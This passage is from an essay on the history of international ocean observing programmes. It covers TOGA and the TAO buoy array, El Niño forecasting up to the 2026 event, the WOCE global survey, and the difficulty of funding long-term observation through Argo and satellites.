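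Moorings were the best remaining option. Researchers had placed the first set across the equatorial Pacific in 1979, during FGGE, and NOAA had since supported development of a new type, ATLAS. Stanley Hayes of NOAA proposed using ATLAS moorings for a much larger network, the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array.

Hayes based the spacing of the buoys on thirty years of wind records from Pacific islands, which suggested that winds varied together over 2–3 degrees of latitude (roughly 300 km) and about 15 degrees of longitude (roughly 1,700 km). The buoys could therefore be much further apart east to west than north to south. The array extended from 8°S to 8°N because a model study had found that simulating sea temperatures accurately required good wind data to about 7 degrees on either side of the equator.

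Each ATLAS buoy is anchored to the seabed by a line. The buoy measures wind, air temperature, humidity and sea surface temperature, and sensors on the line measure water temperature at ten depths down to 500 metres. Five stations on the equator also measured currents. The buoy sends hourly averages to shore through the Argos satellite system, and weather centres can use them immediately. The full record stays on tape in the buoy until a ship replaces the buoy, typically after six months.

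NOAA and other research funders paid for the core of the array, and France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan contributed to the moorings in the western Pacific. The array needed one or two ships full time, and a suitable ship cost $4–5 million a year. Fishing crews sometimes damaged the buoys. Budgets, ship time and the need for international agreement slowed construction, so the array of about 70 moorings was not complete until the end of 1994, just as TOGA finished. The question of who would fund it after TOGA was a major factor in its later decline.

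### The Cane–Zebiak forecast of 1986

The first successful forecast with a coupled model came before any of this was in place. Mark Cane and Stephen Zebiak of Columbia University's Lamont observatory had built a fairly simple model of the tropical Pacific. It took each month's normal climate from observations and calculated only departures from it, so it could not drift into an unrealistic climate. Such drift was a problem in more complex models for years.

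To start a forecast, the researchers drove the model ocean with past winds, taken mostly from merchant ships' reports. They used no measurements of sea temperature, at the surface or below it. As the forecast ran forward, the simulated ocean warmed or cooled the air above it, which changed the winds, and the new winds then changed the ocean.

In early 1986 the model predicted an El Niño later that year. The National Research Council judged the forecast for January 1987, made a year ahead, essentially accurate, although the rapid warming began about three months later than predicted. One correct forecast could be luck, but the result suggested that much of the Pacific's memory lies in the heat of its upper layers, and that past winds largely determine how this heat is distributed.

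TOGA deserves only limited credit for the forecast, because Zebiak had developed the ocean part of the model by 1984 and the TAO array did not yet exist. The programme's main contribution was to turn this kind of experiment into something several centres could do routinely.

### The delayed oscillator

Researchers then took the model apart to see why its El Niños ended. In the late 1980s Suarez and Schopf, and separately Battisti and Hirst, reduced the cycle to a single equation:

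$$\frac{dT}{dt} = aT(t) - bT(t-\tau) - \varepsilon T^3$$

Here $T$ is how far the sea surface temperature in the eastern Pacific is above normal, and $dT/dt$ is how fast that difference is changing.

- $aT(t)$ is Bjerknes's feedback. Warm water weakens the winds, which makes the water warmer still.
- $-bT(t-\tau)$ is a delayed cooling effect. It depends on how warm the water was at an earlier time, $\tau$ ago.
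- $-\varepsilon T^3$ limits the size of an event. It is tiny for small warmings and grows quickly for large ones.

The delay comes from waves inside the ocean. Weakening trade winds deepen the thermocline in the east but also set off slow Rossby waves, which travel west and raise the thermocline as they pass. The Rossby waves reflect off the western edge of the Pacific as faster Kelvin waves, which return along the equator and bring cold water closer to the surface in the east. Boutle and colleagues estimate 262 days for the westward trip and 87 days for the return, so the delay $\tau$ is about 349 days.

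One cycle can be worked through in units where $a$ and $\varepsilon$ are 1, with $b$ set to 0.7. Early in an El Niño, $T$ might be 0.5, while the temperature one delay earlier was normal. The equation gives $0.5 - 0 - 0.125 = 0.375$, so the water is still warming. Later, $T$ might be 0.9 both now and one delay earlier. The rate is then $0.9 - 0.63 - 0.729 = -0.459$, and the water cools. When $T$ is back to zero, waves from the warm period are still arriving. If $T$ was 0.8 one delay earlier, the rate is $-0.56$, and the Pacific cools past normal into La Niña. The same process then runs in reverse. With one plausible set of values, Boutle and colleagues obtain a full cycle of 3.5 years, close to the observed average.

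Real El Niños are much less regular. Random weather could account for this, or the interaction between ocean and atmosphere might itself be irregular. Wang describes three other ways for an event to end, including one in which the equatorial Pacific gradually loses its stored heat, and argues that all of them may operate. On another view, bursts of westerly wind trigger each event, and there is no self-sustaining cycle. Researchers are still adjusting the original equation, as in *A distributed-delay model for the El Niño Southern Oscillation* (2026).

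### TOGA COARE

The Coupled Ocean–Atmosphere Response Experiment (TOGA COARE) examined the warm pool of the western Pacific, where the sea surface is above 29°C. Models performed poorly there because scientists did not know accurately enough how much heat, moisture and momentum passed between the sea and the air. American scientists planned the experiment, and the TOGA board adopted it in December 1988. Nineteen nations contributed. The most intensive work, with ships, aircraft and weather radars, lasted from November 1992 to February 1993.

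In late December a strong burst of westerly wind lasted about two weeks. It pushed warm surface water east and set off a Kelvin wave that deepened the thermocline and warmed the surface across the Pacific. This was direct evidence of how a short spell of weather can affect a much slower climate cycle.

Rain mattered more than many models allowed for. It leaves a thin layer of fresher, lighter water at the surface, which warms or cools quickly because it mixes less with the water below. Over days to weeks, the team could account for the heat entering and leaving the ocean to within about 10 watts per square metre. They also produced a better formula for estimating these exchanges in light winds.

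COARE was among the most expensive parts of TOGA, and some scientists would have preferred to study larger-scale processes with a clearer link to forecasting. Their objection had some merit, since the results came too late to affect TOGA's own forecasts much. But the experiment would have been far smaller without the other countries' ships, aircraft and staff.

### How good the forecasts were

Forecasters often measure skill by the correlation between predicted and observed temperatures, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no relationship. A useful forecast has to do better than assuming that today's unusual warmth or cold will continue. Because the ocean changes slowly, that assumption already gives a correlation of about 0.7 after three months and 0.5 after six.

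In tests on events from 1976 to 1983, the Cane–Zebiak model's score stayed above 0.6 for forecasts up to 11 months ahead. These were hindcasts, or forecasts of past events, which tend to look better than real forecasts. By the end of TOGA, a more complex model at the US weather centre scored about 0.8 at two seasons ahead. Without measurements from below the ocean surface, its score fell to about 0.6. This is good evidence that the kind of data TAO supplies improves forecasts, although the National Research Council thought the full array was too new to assess properly.

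Forecast skill also depended on the decade and the season. Every type of model missed some of the warming of 1990–94. Forecasts made in the northern spring were much worse than average, a problem known as the spring predictability barrier. The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 was the first that forecasters could follow with the complete array. Unlike in 1982, they saw it developing, but most models underestimated its peak strength.

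### The record El Niño of 2026

The spring barrier was still a problem in 2026. In February, the *ENSO Forecast* from IRI, a research institute that grew out of a proposal the TOGA board had supported, put the chance of El Niño at around 60% from early summer onwards. Models then suggested a fairly modest event. By early March, according to Skeptical Science's *The El Niño cometh* (2026), several groups had changed their forecasts and a very strong El Niño looked possible.

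The model forecasts soon all showed El Niño developing but differed on its strength. ECMWF's *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?* reports that the centre's individual runs from April ranged from 1.7°C to 3.3°C above normal for September in Niño 3.4, a region of the central Pacific that forecasters use as a standard measure. The low end would have been a fairly ordinary strong event, while the high end was well above the previous record of about 2.75°C, set in 2015–16.

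The Pacific then warmed quickly. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2026) puts the index at 1°C in May, 1.6°C in June and above 2°C in early July. Once the July forecasts were available, *The Strongest El Niño Ever* (Hausfather, 2026) combined 667 runs from 14 models and found a median predicted peak of 3.6°C and about a 90% chance of a record. *‘Super El Niño’ reaches ‘remarkable’ all-time record* (Hausfather, 2026) reported that the event was starting to reach record levels by 21 September. On 3 December, WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) described it as close to its peak.

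Forecasters therefore had the direction right by April, and by July they were confidently and correctly predicting a record. The size of the peak is harder to judge before it has passed. In October, *El Niño 2026* (Massoud, 2026) gave an expected peak of 3.38°C, which suggests that the July median may have been a little high. The forecasts were still much better than in 1982, and governments and aid agencies had months to prepare.

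Some researchers claim that machine learning can forecast El Niño further ahead. *El Nino Prediction Based on Weather Forecast and Geographical Time-series Data* (2026) cites a neural network that predicts the Niño 3.4 index 22–24 months ahead, but warns that such models are often not tested in real time or on unseen data, and that some have struggled with extremely strong events. The shortage of examples is also a serious problem. Boutle and colleagues counted only 29 El Niños since 1899, and a flexible model can fit so few events closely yet still predict the next one poorly.

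Simpler methods remain competitive. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) finds that a few past monthly values of the index provide substantial skill, and that more complicated models do not systematically improve on this. US CLIVAR, the American counterpart of the WCRP's ocean project, describes a statistical model that needs little computing power and has useful skill up to 15 months ahead. The model predicted a 2026 El Niño of up to 3°C.

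### Why TOGA succeeded, and who deserves the credit

TOGA addressed an unusually narrow question, partly because there was no money left for anything broader. This let its planners rank measurements by their value for forecasting El Niño, and they ranked wind and the temperature at and below the sea surface highest. When the expected satellites did not become available, the planners knew which measurements they had to obtain by other means.

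Forecasts also gave TOGA a product that anyone could check within about a year. Around 1990 its American advisers noticed that work on prediction was lagging and recommended a special programme, which NOAA then funded. The fixed end date probably made TOGA easier to approve, but it also left the TAO array without a settled source of money. TOGA had some luck too, since an El Niño arrived soon after the first coupled forecast, in a decade when the cycle was comparatively easy to predict.

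US agencies have the strongest claim to credit for the central achievements. Americans designed the array, built the first successful forecasting model and planned COARE, and their government paid about half the direct cost. US agencies could also work with other countries without the WCRP. For example, the United States had separate agreements with France and Australia for measurements from ships, and with China and Indonesia for work in the western Pacific.

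But American agencies were not always reliable on their own. In 1972 NOAA closed weather and sea-level stations on two Pacific islands just as an El Niño was beginning, despite a protest from Bjerknes, who had used one station's long record in his research. Wyrtki had to rebuild the sea-level network with money from the National Science Foundation. Agencies can still close stations under an international plan with published requirements, but they can see who else depends on the data.

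The United States could probably have produced the early forecasts and the eastern part of the array alone. International coordination mattered more for the western Pacific moorings, the drifters and the scale of COARE, where other countries supplied equipment and staff that American budgets did not cover. The international committee was much less successful when it added goals that no country had agreed to fund.

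## The World Ocean Circulation Experiment

While TOGA concentrated on the upper layers of the tropical oceans, the World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE) set out to measure the whole ocean from the surface to the seabed. Nearly 30 countries took measurements between 1990 and 1998, and scientists continued analysing them until 2002. An international steering group planned the survey lines and then had to find a country willing to pay for each one. The WOCE project office published lists of what each country had promised, so it is possible to check which promises they kept.

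### Why no country could survey the ocean alone

Ocean currents carry heat from the tropics towards the poles. In the North Atlantic and around Antarctica, cold surface water becomes dense enough to sink, carrying down heat and carbon dioxide absorbed from the air. Some of this water stays below for centuries. Models therefore need a realistic ocean to predict how fast the surface will warm. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *World Ocean Circulation Experiment Implementation Plan* (1988), scientists' inability to describe and model ocean circulation was the main obstacle to predicting climate decades ahead.

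Hardly anyone was measuring this circulation in the early 1980s. Research ships had made very few complete ocean crossings since the International Geophysical Year, and the last global survey of ocean chemistry had covered only 121 stations, or sampling stops, in six years. WOCE's basic survey needed about 10,000. In 1992 Spain's ship *Hespérides* completed 112 stations on one Atlantic line in a month. At that rate, a single ship would have needed more than seven years at sea without a break. Even a rich country with several ships would have needed permission to work in other countries' waters.

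### From a failed satellite to a global plan

In 1978 the American satellite SeaSat measured the height of the sea surface for 100 days before it failed. That was long enough to show that satellites could follow the major currents, since the sea surface is about a metre higher on one side of the Gulf Stream than on the other. The following year the American oceanographer Carl Wunsch proposed a global experiment that would combine satellites with measurements from ships.

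According to an early WOCE newsletter, the programme's international history goes back to GARP, and its steering group, co-chaired by Francis Bretherton and John Woods, first met in August 1983. The group set two goals. The first was to develop models useful for predicting climate change and to collect the data to test them. The second was to find out how well the WOCE data represented the ocean's long-term behaviour and to find methods for detecting long-term changes.

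The plan had three core projects: a description of the global circulation, a study of the Southern Ocean, and a more detailed study of the Atlantic to improve the formulas in ocean models. The steering group welcomed other experiments as long as they did not use resources that the core projects needed. Governments made their first commitments at a conference in Paris in late 1988. NSF's *World Ocean Circulation Experiment* lists five US agencies that supported the work, including NASA and the navy's research office.

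### Ships, floats, moorings and satellites

The most important measurements came from the one-time survey, a grid of lines from coast to coast. Ships stopped at least every 50 km, and their crews lowered an instrument to within 10 metres of the seabed to record temperature, salinity and pressure. They also collected at least 24 water samples at each station. The WOCE Hydrographic Programme Office, which oversaw this work, expected data from 30 countries. In planning, it assumed a speed of 10 knots and a station every 30 nautical miles, or three hours of travel between stations, with no allowance for bad weather.

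Chemists tested the samples for oxygen, nutrients and tracers such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industry began to release CFCs in the twentieth century, so water that contains them must have been at the surface fairly recently.

Because a single survey could not distinguish a lasting change from a seasonal one, the planners wanted ships to repeat some lines one to four times a year and visit a few fixed points every month.

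Floats measured the deep currents. Earlier floats needed a network of underwater listening stations, which limited them to one region. A new type called ALACE drifted at depth and rose at intervals to report its position by satellite. Of the first ten prototypes, seven were still working after more than a year in the South Atlantic. WOCE scientists eventually released over 1,200 ALACE floats and about 900 of the older kind.

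Moored current meters recorded flow at fixed points. An array moored off east Greenland for three years showed that the flow of deep water into the Atlantic was very steady over periods of a month to a few years. The European satellite ERS-1, from 1991, and the American-French TOPEX/Poseidon, from 1992, measured sea surface height worldwide.

### How the countries divided the ocean

In the Atlantic, seven countries used 12 ships to survey 22 numbered lines, according to cruise lists in the WOCE International Project Office's *WOCE observations 1990-1998* (2003). Germany, France and the United States surveyed most of these lines. Most of the Pacific work took place from 1990 to 1995, and a US-led campaign covered most of the Indian Ocean in 1995. Most of the remaining North Atlantic work followed between 1996 and 1998.

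The WOCE International Project Office's *World Ocean Circulation Experiment Newsletter* (1991) used "commitment" loosely, for both finished cruises and unfunded items in national plans. The share of commitments without a date fell from 40% in February 1991 to 15% by August, but some survey lines stopped short of the coast and several countries could not carry out the tracer measurements.

| Line | Pledge in August 1991 | Outcome |
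|---|---|---|
| A5, Atlantic | Spain, 1992 | Spain completed it on time |
| A15, Atlantic | United States, 1992 | The United States completed it in 1994 |
| A2, Atlantic | Britain, no date | Germany surveyed it in 1994 and 1997 |
| A3, Atlantic | Soviet Union, 1993 | Russia completed it in 1993, with no tracer data listed |
| A4, Atlantic | Soviet Union, 1994 | Not completed |
| A18, Atlantic | United States, no date | Not completed |
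| I5, Indian Ocean | None needed, since the office counted a 1987 survey | Not completed to plan |
| I6, Indian Ocean | France, 1993 | Not completed to plan |
| P5 and P7, Pacific | None | Not completed |

These gaps are small compared with the whole grid, and most of the delays lasted a year or two. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably explains the loss of A4, although Russia still surveyed A3. The P5 and P7 lines show the steering group's position more clearly, since it could ask for a line across the Pacific but depended on a country volunteering to survey it.

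The group did have some influence. Its International Project Office kept publishing tallies, such as the *Summary of resource commitments* (1993), that showed agencies where the gaps were. The programme also set its accuracy standards at the highest level attainable in the early 1990s, around 0.001°C for temperature. If a cruise fell short, the organisers counted it as a repeat cruise and not as part of the one-time survey. Scientists could still use its data, but the country's part of the one-time survey remained undone.

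The delays harmed the science because the planners wanted a snapshot of the ocean over about five years, and the period grew longer as money and ships ran short. Allyn Clarke warned at the opening of a 1991 steering group meeting that combining data from different years would increase the errors, and that nobody had enough measurements to say by how much. He asked whether WOCE should concentrate its ships on one ocean at a time. An intergovernmental panel later asked countries to finish each ocean quickly, but France, for example, had too few resources to survey all its South Atlantic lines together. By June 1995 ship schedules were fixed until the end of 1997, and the panel could do little to change them.

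### How to calculate the heat carried by the ocean

Instruments on a survey line measure temperature and salinity, but the heat the ocean carries also depends on how fast the water moves. Oceanographers can work out much of this from its density. Away from the surface and the equator, pressure differences nearly balance the effect of the Earth's rotation. If a line runs from west to east, density differences between stations show how the northward speed $v$ changes with height $z$:

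$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial z} = -\frac{g}{\rho_0 f}\,\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x}$$

Here $\rho$ is density, $\rho_0$ is its typical value, $x$ is distance to the east, $g$ is gravity, and $f$ depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The equation gives only the change in speed with depth, so the researchers also need the actual speed at one depth. Floats and current meters can help determine that speed. The researchers estimate the additional flow near the surface from wind data.

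The heat transport $H$ is then the sum over the whole section:

$$H = \iint \rho\, c_p\, \theta\, v \;dz\,dx$$

Here $\theta$ is the temperature corrected for pressure, and $c_p$ is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of seawater by one degree. The northward and southward flows must approximately balance, or the result will depend on whether the temperatures are in Celsius or kelvin.

Suppose that 18 million cubic metres of water per second flow north across the Atlantic at an average of 20°C, and the same amount returns at depth at 4°C. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4.1 million joules, so

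$$H \approx (18\times10^{6})\times(4.1\times10^{6})\times(20-4) \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{watts}.$$

This is 1.2 petawatts, roughly 60 times the rate at which people use energy. An error of 2 million cubic metres per second in the flow would change this figure by about 0.13 petawatts.

In *Large-scale mass transports, water mass formation, and diffusivities*, Ganachaud (2003) used the survey lines as the walls of large boxes to reduce such errors. The water entering each box had to match the water leaving it, and properties such as salt and silica had to balance approximately. This produced about 1,200 equations with 3,000 unknowns, so he also had to decide in advance how large the unknown speeds and mixing rates were likely to be.

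Alexandre Ganachaud estimated that 16 ± 2 million cubic metres of deep water formed per second in the northern Atlantic, and that the southward flow had grown to 23 ± 3 million by 30°S. His estimate for bottom water formation in the Southern Ocean was less certain, at 21 ± 6 million. He and Wunsch separately estimated that the Atlantic carried about 1.3 ± 0.15 petawatts of heat northward at 24°N. Estimates for all the oceans combined at that latitude are around 2 petawatts, with an uncertainty of a few tenths.

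Stammer, Hill and Marshall (2001) estimated heat transports by another method, using an ocean model adjusted to fit six years of data. The results agreed with the box calculations over most of the world, but in the North Atlantic they were half as large as earlier estimates. The uncertainty quoted for one method can therefore be much smaller than the disagreement between methods. WOCE gave oceanographers far better data than they had before, but they still needed a model or a set of assumptions to calculate the circulation from the data.

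### The carbon survey

Many WOCE ships also carried chemists from the Joint Global Ocean Flux Study (JGOFS), a separate international programme on ocean carbon. Because the ships were already stopping to collect water from every depth, JGOFS could measure carbon without organising another global survey. On a French cruise in early 1994, for instance, the team took carbon samples at 145 of 234 stations.

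Seawater contains natural carbon, so chemists have to estimate how much of the total came from human activity. In 2004 a team led by Christopher Sabine of NOAA used the survey to calculate that the ocean had absorbed about 118 billion tonnes of human-made carbon between 1800 and 1994, with an uncertainty of 19 billion. This was among WOCE's most useful results, although carbon was not one of its two goals.

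### Persuading scientists to share their data

In the late 1980s, no system could check and combine measurements from so many countries. WOCE set up data centres in laboratories that already had experience with a particular kind of data. Independent experts checked the ship measurements. Cruise reports were due within a month, and data measured on board were due within six months.

Scientists worried that others would publish results from their data first. The organisers promised that no centre would release a data set without permission from the scientist who collected it. Scientists could therefore hand over their measurements for checking and safekeeping while they finished their own papers.

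According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *IOC-WMO Intergovernmental WOCE Panel, Third Session* (1995), every participating country had overdue ship data. Of the 1992 temperature profiles that merchant ships first sent by radio or satellite, the data centres had received only 13% at full resolution. Some scientists were reluctant to part with their data, others were too busy, and the centres had too few staff to chase them. The data system cost $2.2 million a year, about 2% of WOCE's total, whereas many other programmes spent 10–20% of their budgets on data management. Those figures imply that WOCE cost around $110 million a year, nearly all of it controlled by individual countries.

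The office issued the complete data set on two DVDs in November 2002, about five years after most of the measurements ended. This was slow by present standards, but it changed what oceanographers expected from a large survey. Scientists on the ship surveys that followed are asked for preliminary data within weeks of a cruise and no longer have a veto. WOCE was partly responsible for these changes, but the internet also made sharing data far easier during the 1990s.

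### Where WOCE fell short

WOCE did worst at repeated measurements. Ships repeated many lines in the western Pacific and North Atlantic but few elsewhere, and monthly visits continued at only a small number of fixed stations. This made its second goal harder to meet, because it is hard to tell whether the 1990s were typical without a long series of measurements. WOCE also did not survey the Arctic Ocean. Some lines stopped short of the coast, where the strongest currents often run, because countries had not allowed ships into their waters.

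To convert satellite measurements of sea surface height into current speed, scientists need to know the shape the surface would have if the water were still, which depends on gravity. In 1995 they knew this shape only to within about a metre at the scales that mattered, and they needed to know it to within a few centimetres. The panel asked for a dedicated gravity satellite, but the European Space Agency did not launch one until 2009.

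In 1991 Clarke complained more about the scientists. He thought too few of them wanted to combine different kinds of data into a picture of the whole ocean, and said that WOCE had to be "more than simply a checking off" of lines and instruments. Chemists often cared most about the samples from their own cruises, and modellers were keen to move on to their next model. National funding may have encouraged this, since an agency could easily see whether its ship had completed a cruise, but nobody in particular was responsible for a global synthesis. According to John Church, the steering group's co-chair, countries still had to decide in 1995 where to carry out the synthesis and how to pay for it.

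Church could also point to early successes. The new estimates of ocean heat transport differed significantly from those in models then used for climate forecasts, and measured rates of vertical mixing were much lower than those in the models. These findings gave modellers specific errors to correct. The 2018 review's claim that WOCE would have been impossible without the WCRP is believable for the global grid and common standards, but less convincing for individual lines, because ships had completed several of them before the field phase began.

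### What later surveys have found

Ships have kept resurveying many of the WOCE lines about once a decade. NOAA describes a second round under CLIVAR and carbon researchers, followed by the present programme, GO-SHIP. The *Rationale For Repeat Hydrography Surveys* treats the WOCE and JGOFS measurements as the baseline for detecting change. The work still requires ships because the Argo network's standard floats descend only to 2,000 metres.

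In *Deep and abyssal ocean warming from 35 years of repeat hydrography*, Desbruyères, Purkey and colleagues (2016) compared repeated ship measurements along the same lines and found that the water below 2,000 metres had warmed between 1991 and 2010. Averaged over the Earth's whole surface, the heat gain was 0.065 ± 0.040 watts per square metre. The warming is clear, but the uncertainty is more than half the estimate. *Refined Estimates of Global Ocean Deep and Abyssal Decadal Warming Trends* (2024) added data from newer, deeper-diving floats to map the warming in more detail, and found it was strongest around the bottom water that forms near Antarctica.

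Two surveys ten years apart can miss changes that happen between them. The deepest water in the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, was about 1.3°C in both 1981 and 1990, but it was about 0.15°C warmer from 1986 to 1989.

*North Atlantic ventilation change over the past three decades* (2025) uses CFC measurements to estimate how long ago water was last at the surface. The average age rose by 6.8 years between the 1990s and 2000s, then by another 10 years by the 2010s. These increases are very large, since the average would rise by only about one year each year if no new surface water arrived at all. However, the averages include all available stations, so differences in where the ships sampled may explain part of the change.

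The Labrador Sea has a better record because Canada's Bedford Institute of Oceanography surveyed the WOCE line there from 1990 to 2019. *Concurrent warming, freshening and cessation of deep convection in the Labrador Sea* (2025) combines these surveys with older ship records and Argo data up to 2025. It links warmer, fresher water and the end of deep winter mixing to a record high sea level in the region. WOCE's planners had wanted surveys much like the Canadian ones in many other parts of the ocean.

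## Keeping ocean observing systems running after the research programmes ended

TOGA and WOCE both had end dates, but the instruments they developed become more useful the longer they keep working. Forecasters need this week's temperatures from the Pacific, and climate scientists need the same measurements for decades, since nobody can fill a gap later.

Research funding is poorly suited to long-term ocean observation. Science agencies award it for a few years at a time, usually on the advice of other scientists, who look for new findings. A buoy's twentieth year of readings seldom counts as one, even though it makes the previous nineteen more valuable. Operational funding pays for services that an agency has a duty to provide, such as weather forecasts. Agency managers and legislatures control this money, which normally continues from year to year. NOAA's 2005 policy defined operations as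 "sustained, systematic, reliable, and robust mission activities" backed by an institutional commitment.

An observing system that starts with research money needs an operational agency to take it over. Few countries have an agency with a duty to measure the deep ocean, though most have one with a duty to forecast the weather.

### The TAO array after TOGA

At first the TAO array seemed to have escaped this problem. In 1995 it became part of the WCRP's CLIVAR project and of two new international observing systems, none of which could pay for it. NOAA commissioned a ship, the *Ka'imimoana*, to service the moorings east of 165°E, and in 1997 the US Congress authorised long-term support. By 2000 Japan was maintaining the moorings further west with its own TRITON buoys. NOAA's Pacific Marine Environmental Laboratory in Seattle, which had designed the American buoys, still ran the rest.

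*The Tropical Atmosphere Ocean Array (TAO) Refresh* (Bouchard, Bernard and colleagues, 2014) describes the array's transfer to the National Data Buoy Center from the centre's point of view. In 2002 a NOAA review team pointed out that the agency's research office was running several systems that had in effect become operational. It recommended moving them to offices with an operational mandate, and NOAA's head agreed. This was reasonable, since the buoy centre belonged to the National Weather Service and already looked after weather buoys. But NOAA had never successfully transferred an ocean observing system for climate. The transfer took place between 2005 and 2007, starting with data processing on shore, followed by the work at sea.

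The buoy centre also replaced ageing equipment. Its new buoys sent measurements every ten minutes through the Iridium satellite system. In a three-month comparison in 2009, they delivered more than 95% of their data, compared with 75% for the older type. Some later carried cameras to identify fishing crews who pulled the buoys aside and then let go, so that they could net the fish gathered underneath. The system still needed a ship because the moorings were designed to last only about a year.

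NOAA decommissioned the *Ka'imimoana* in 2012, according to *Landmark buoys across tropical Pacific Ocean get makeover*. Route Fifty's *Forecast warms for El Niño monitoring system* (2014) reported that maintaining and upgrading the buoys cost about $10 million a year at the time, and that nearly half of them failed within two years. The array had usually returned 80–90% of its data, but the figure fell to around 40%, and *The Revitalized Tropical Atmosphere-Ocean Array (TAO)* gives a low of 28% in March 2014.

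At the same time, Japan closed about thirteen sites in stages, leaving only two TRITON moorings west of 165°E. Observations had recovered in the central and eastern Pacific by 2015, but not in the west. Forecasters therefore lost measurements where they most needed them to watch for westerly wind bursts.

The effect on forecasts is harder to measure. In June 2014 Tim Stockdale of ECMWF told The Guardian (*Predicting El Niño blindfolded?*) that the observing system had never been in such poor repair, but that the signal was already big enough to be confident of an El Niño that year. The Pacific warmed only weakly in 2014, and the strong El Niño came a year later. It is unclear whether a full array would have changed the forecast, since Argo floats and satellites were still supplying data. *Tropical Pacific Observing System*, a review by scientists involved in the later redesign, cites several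 studies suggesting that the losses harmed monitoring and prediction.

### Why the handover failed

The people involved explain the array's decline differently. Michael McPhaden, who had run the array in Seattle, included a slide called "The Collapse of TAO" in a 2014 laboratory review (McPhaden 2014, *Global Tropical Moored Buoy Array*). It marks the change from research to operational management and the retirement of the ship. Bouchard and colleagues mention budget constraints. Kessler, Cravatte and colleagues (2021), in *Final Report of TPOS 2020*, mostly blame a failure to appreciate how many different people needed the data. They say the array's purpose became too narrow, fewer people used it, and the agencies lost interest.

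The timing suggests that a lack of ship time was the immediate cause of the collapse. The buoy centre had taken over the array several years earlier. NOAA then completed six service cruises in 2014, and data availability had risen above 80% by November, according to GOOS's *NOAA TAO Equatorial Pacific Ocean Data Availability Exceeds Targets*. An operational office could evidently run the array when it had ships. The loss of interest that Kessler and colleagues describe may explain why NOAA let the ship go without a proper replacement. The transfer moved responsibility for the buoys into operations but did not protect the money for reaching them when budgets became tight.

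France, Brazil and the United States set up an array in the tropical Atlantic in 1997, using the same kind of buoy as the Pacific array. The United States supplies most of the equipment and data processing, while Brazil and France provide most of the ship time. The Indian Ocean array has a similar arrangement and grew from 20 to 34 moorings between 2008 and 2014, when the Pacific array was deteriorating. Over six years, countries other than the United States supplied 1,958 of the 3,238 days at sea for the tropical arrays, which McPhaden valued at $60 million.

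When agencies share the ships, a budget cut at one of them is less likely to stop all the maintenance. Sharing does not remove the risk, though. Japan shared the work in the Pacific and still withdrew, and by 2026 the Indian Ocean moorings were also far short of their target.

### Redesigning the Pacific system

A workshop in La Jolla, California, in January 2014 recommended a complete redesign of the observing system in the tropical Pacific. The redesign became the Tropical Pacific Observing System 2020 project (TPOS 2020). No intergovernmental body controlled the project, so it could start without waiting for the next round of annual meetings.

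The designers first asked what forecasters and researchers needed to know. They then worked out which quantities to measure and how often, before considering instruments. For example, they wanted wind measurements over 90% of the tropical Pacific every six hours. Satellites can cover that area, and moorings provide accurate readings to check them against. Argo floats measure temperature and salinity between the lines of moorings. The moorings could therefore be used mainly for what floats and satellites measure poorly, such as rapid changes near the surface and the exchange of heat between sea and air. The project also recommended restoring the western moorings and doubling the number of Argo profiles between 10°N and 10°S.

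Changing the array put the climate record at risk, and the designers debated this for months. A long series from one spot is easy to interpret, but moving the buoy ends it. They concluded that any systematic observations that accurately describe how a phenomenon develops can form a climate record, so not every site had to be kept. This seems right, provided the old and new instruments overlap long enough to be compared. The designers therefore asked for a staged transition with testing.

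The design was much harder to fund than to agree on. TPOS 2020 brought the sponsoring agencies together in a Resource Forum, but Kessler and colleagues admit that this remained "well short of a coordinated portfolio of resources". Some organisations apparently disliked the name because they thought they would have to contribute money. The Argo recommendation was more successful. China deployed 28 new floats, the United States increased its deployments, and the region came close to the planned doubling, according to TPOS 2020's *Tropical Pacific Observing System 2020 at GOOS SC 10-2*. Floats were easier to ask for because a country could add a few without having to maintain a mooring for years.

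### Argo and the weather satellites

Argo grew out of WOCE's ALACE floats. Its floats surface about every ten days, measuring temperature and salinity on the way up. About 30 countries have contributed since deployment began around 2000, with the United States supplying around half. They now keep roughly 4,000 floats working.

Nobody normally repairs a float. When its batteries run out, the network needs a new one, and many kinds of ship can launch it. If countries deploy $D$ floats a year and each lasts $L$ years, the number working eventually settles at

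$$N = D \times L.$$

TPOS 2020 called for 124 floats with chemical and biological sensors near the equator and assumed that countries would deploy 31 a year, which implies that each float lasts four years. If they deployed only 20 a year, the fleet would shrink to 80 over about four years. Argo therefore declines slowly when money runs short, whereas TAO lost half its data within two years. The slow decline gives other countries time to step in, but it also means that an agency can cut its contribution without much visible damage at first.

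Argo has no treaty and no common fund for buying floats. Each country decides what to contribute and pays for it from its own mix of research and operational budgets. The floats that measure ocean chemistry are a newer and smaller part of the network. In *These Ocean Floats Offer Unique Early-Warning Capabilities. We Shouldn’t Let Them Go*, Bif and Jones (2026) argue for keeping them because they can show how the 2026 El Niño is changing the nutrients that fisheries depend on.

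Weather satellites have much firmer support. European countries created EUMETSAT by treaty in the 1980s to run theirs. Its member states share the costs according to national income and commit to programmes that last for decades. In the United States, NOAA runs the satellites with money from Congress. Weather services would notice the loss of a satellite within hours, so governments have a strong reason to order a replacement before the old one fails.

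The satellite record of sea level is an example of a successful handover. It began with TOPEX/Poseidon, a research mission. NOAA and EUMETSAT, which needed the data for their own work, joined the American and French space agencies as partners in a successor, Jason-2, launched in 2008. The record passed to them without a gap. Each new satellite in the series flew close to the previous one for several months so that scientists could correct for differences between the instruments.

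Satellites that contribute less to daily forecasts are more vulnerable. Dwyer, McGovern and colleagues summarise a risk analysis presented at a European workshop in 2026 in *Global Climate Observation Systems Stocktake Event Summary Report*. Measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth depended on CERES, an American mission already operating beyond its planned lifetime, although NASA had announced a successor. Measurements of water stored on land depended on one mission, GRACE-FO. Most of the atmospheric quantities had stable funding for the next five years, but all of the ocean quantities faced some risk. Weather services use atmospheric data every day, which probably explains much of the difference.

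### What the international bodies can require

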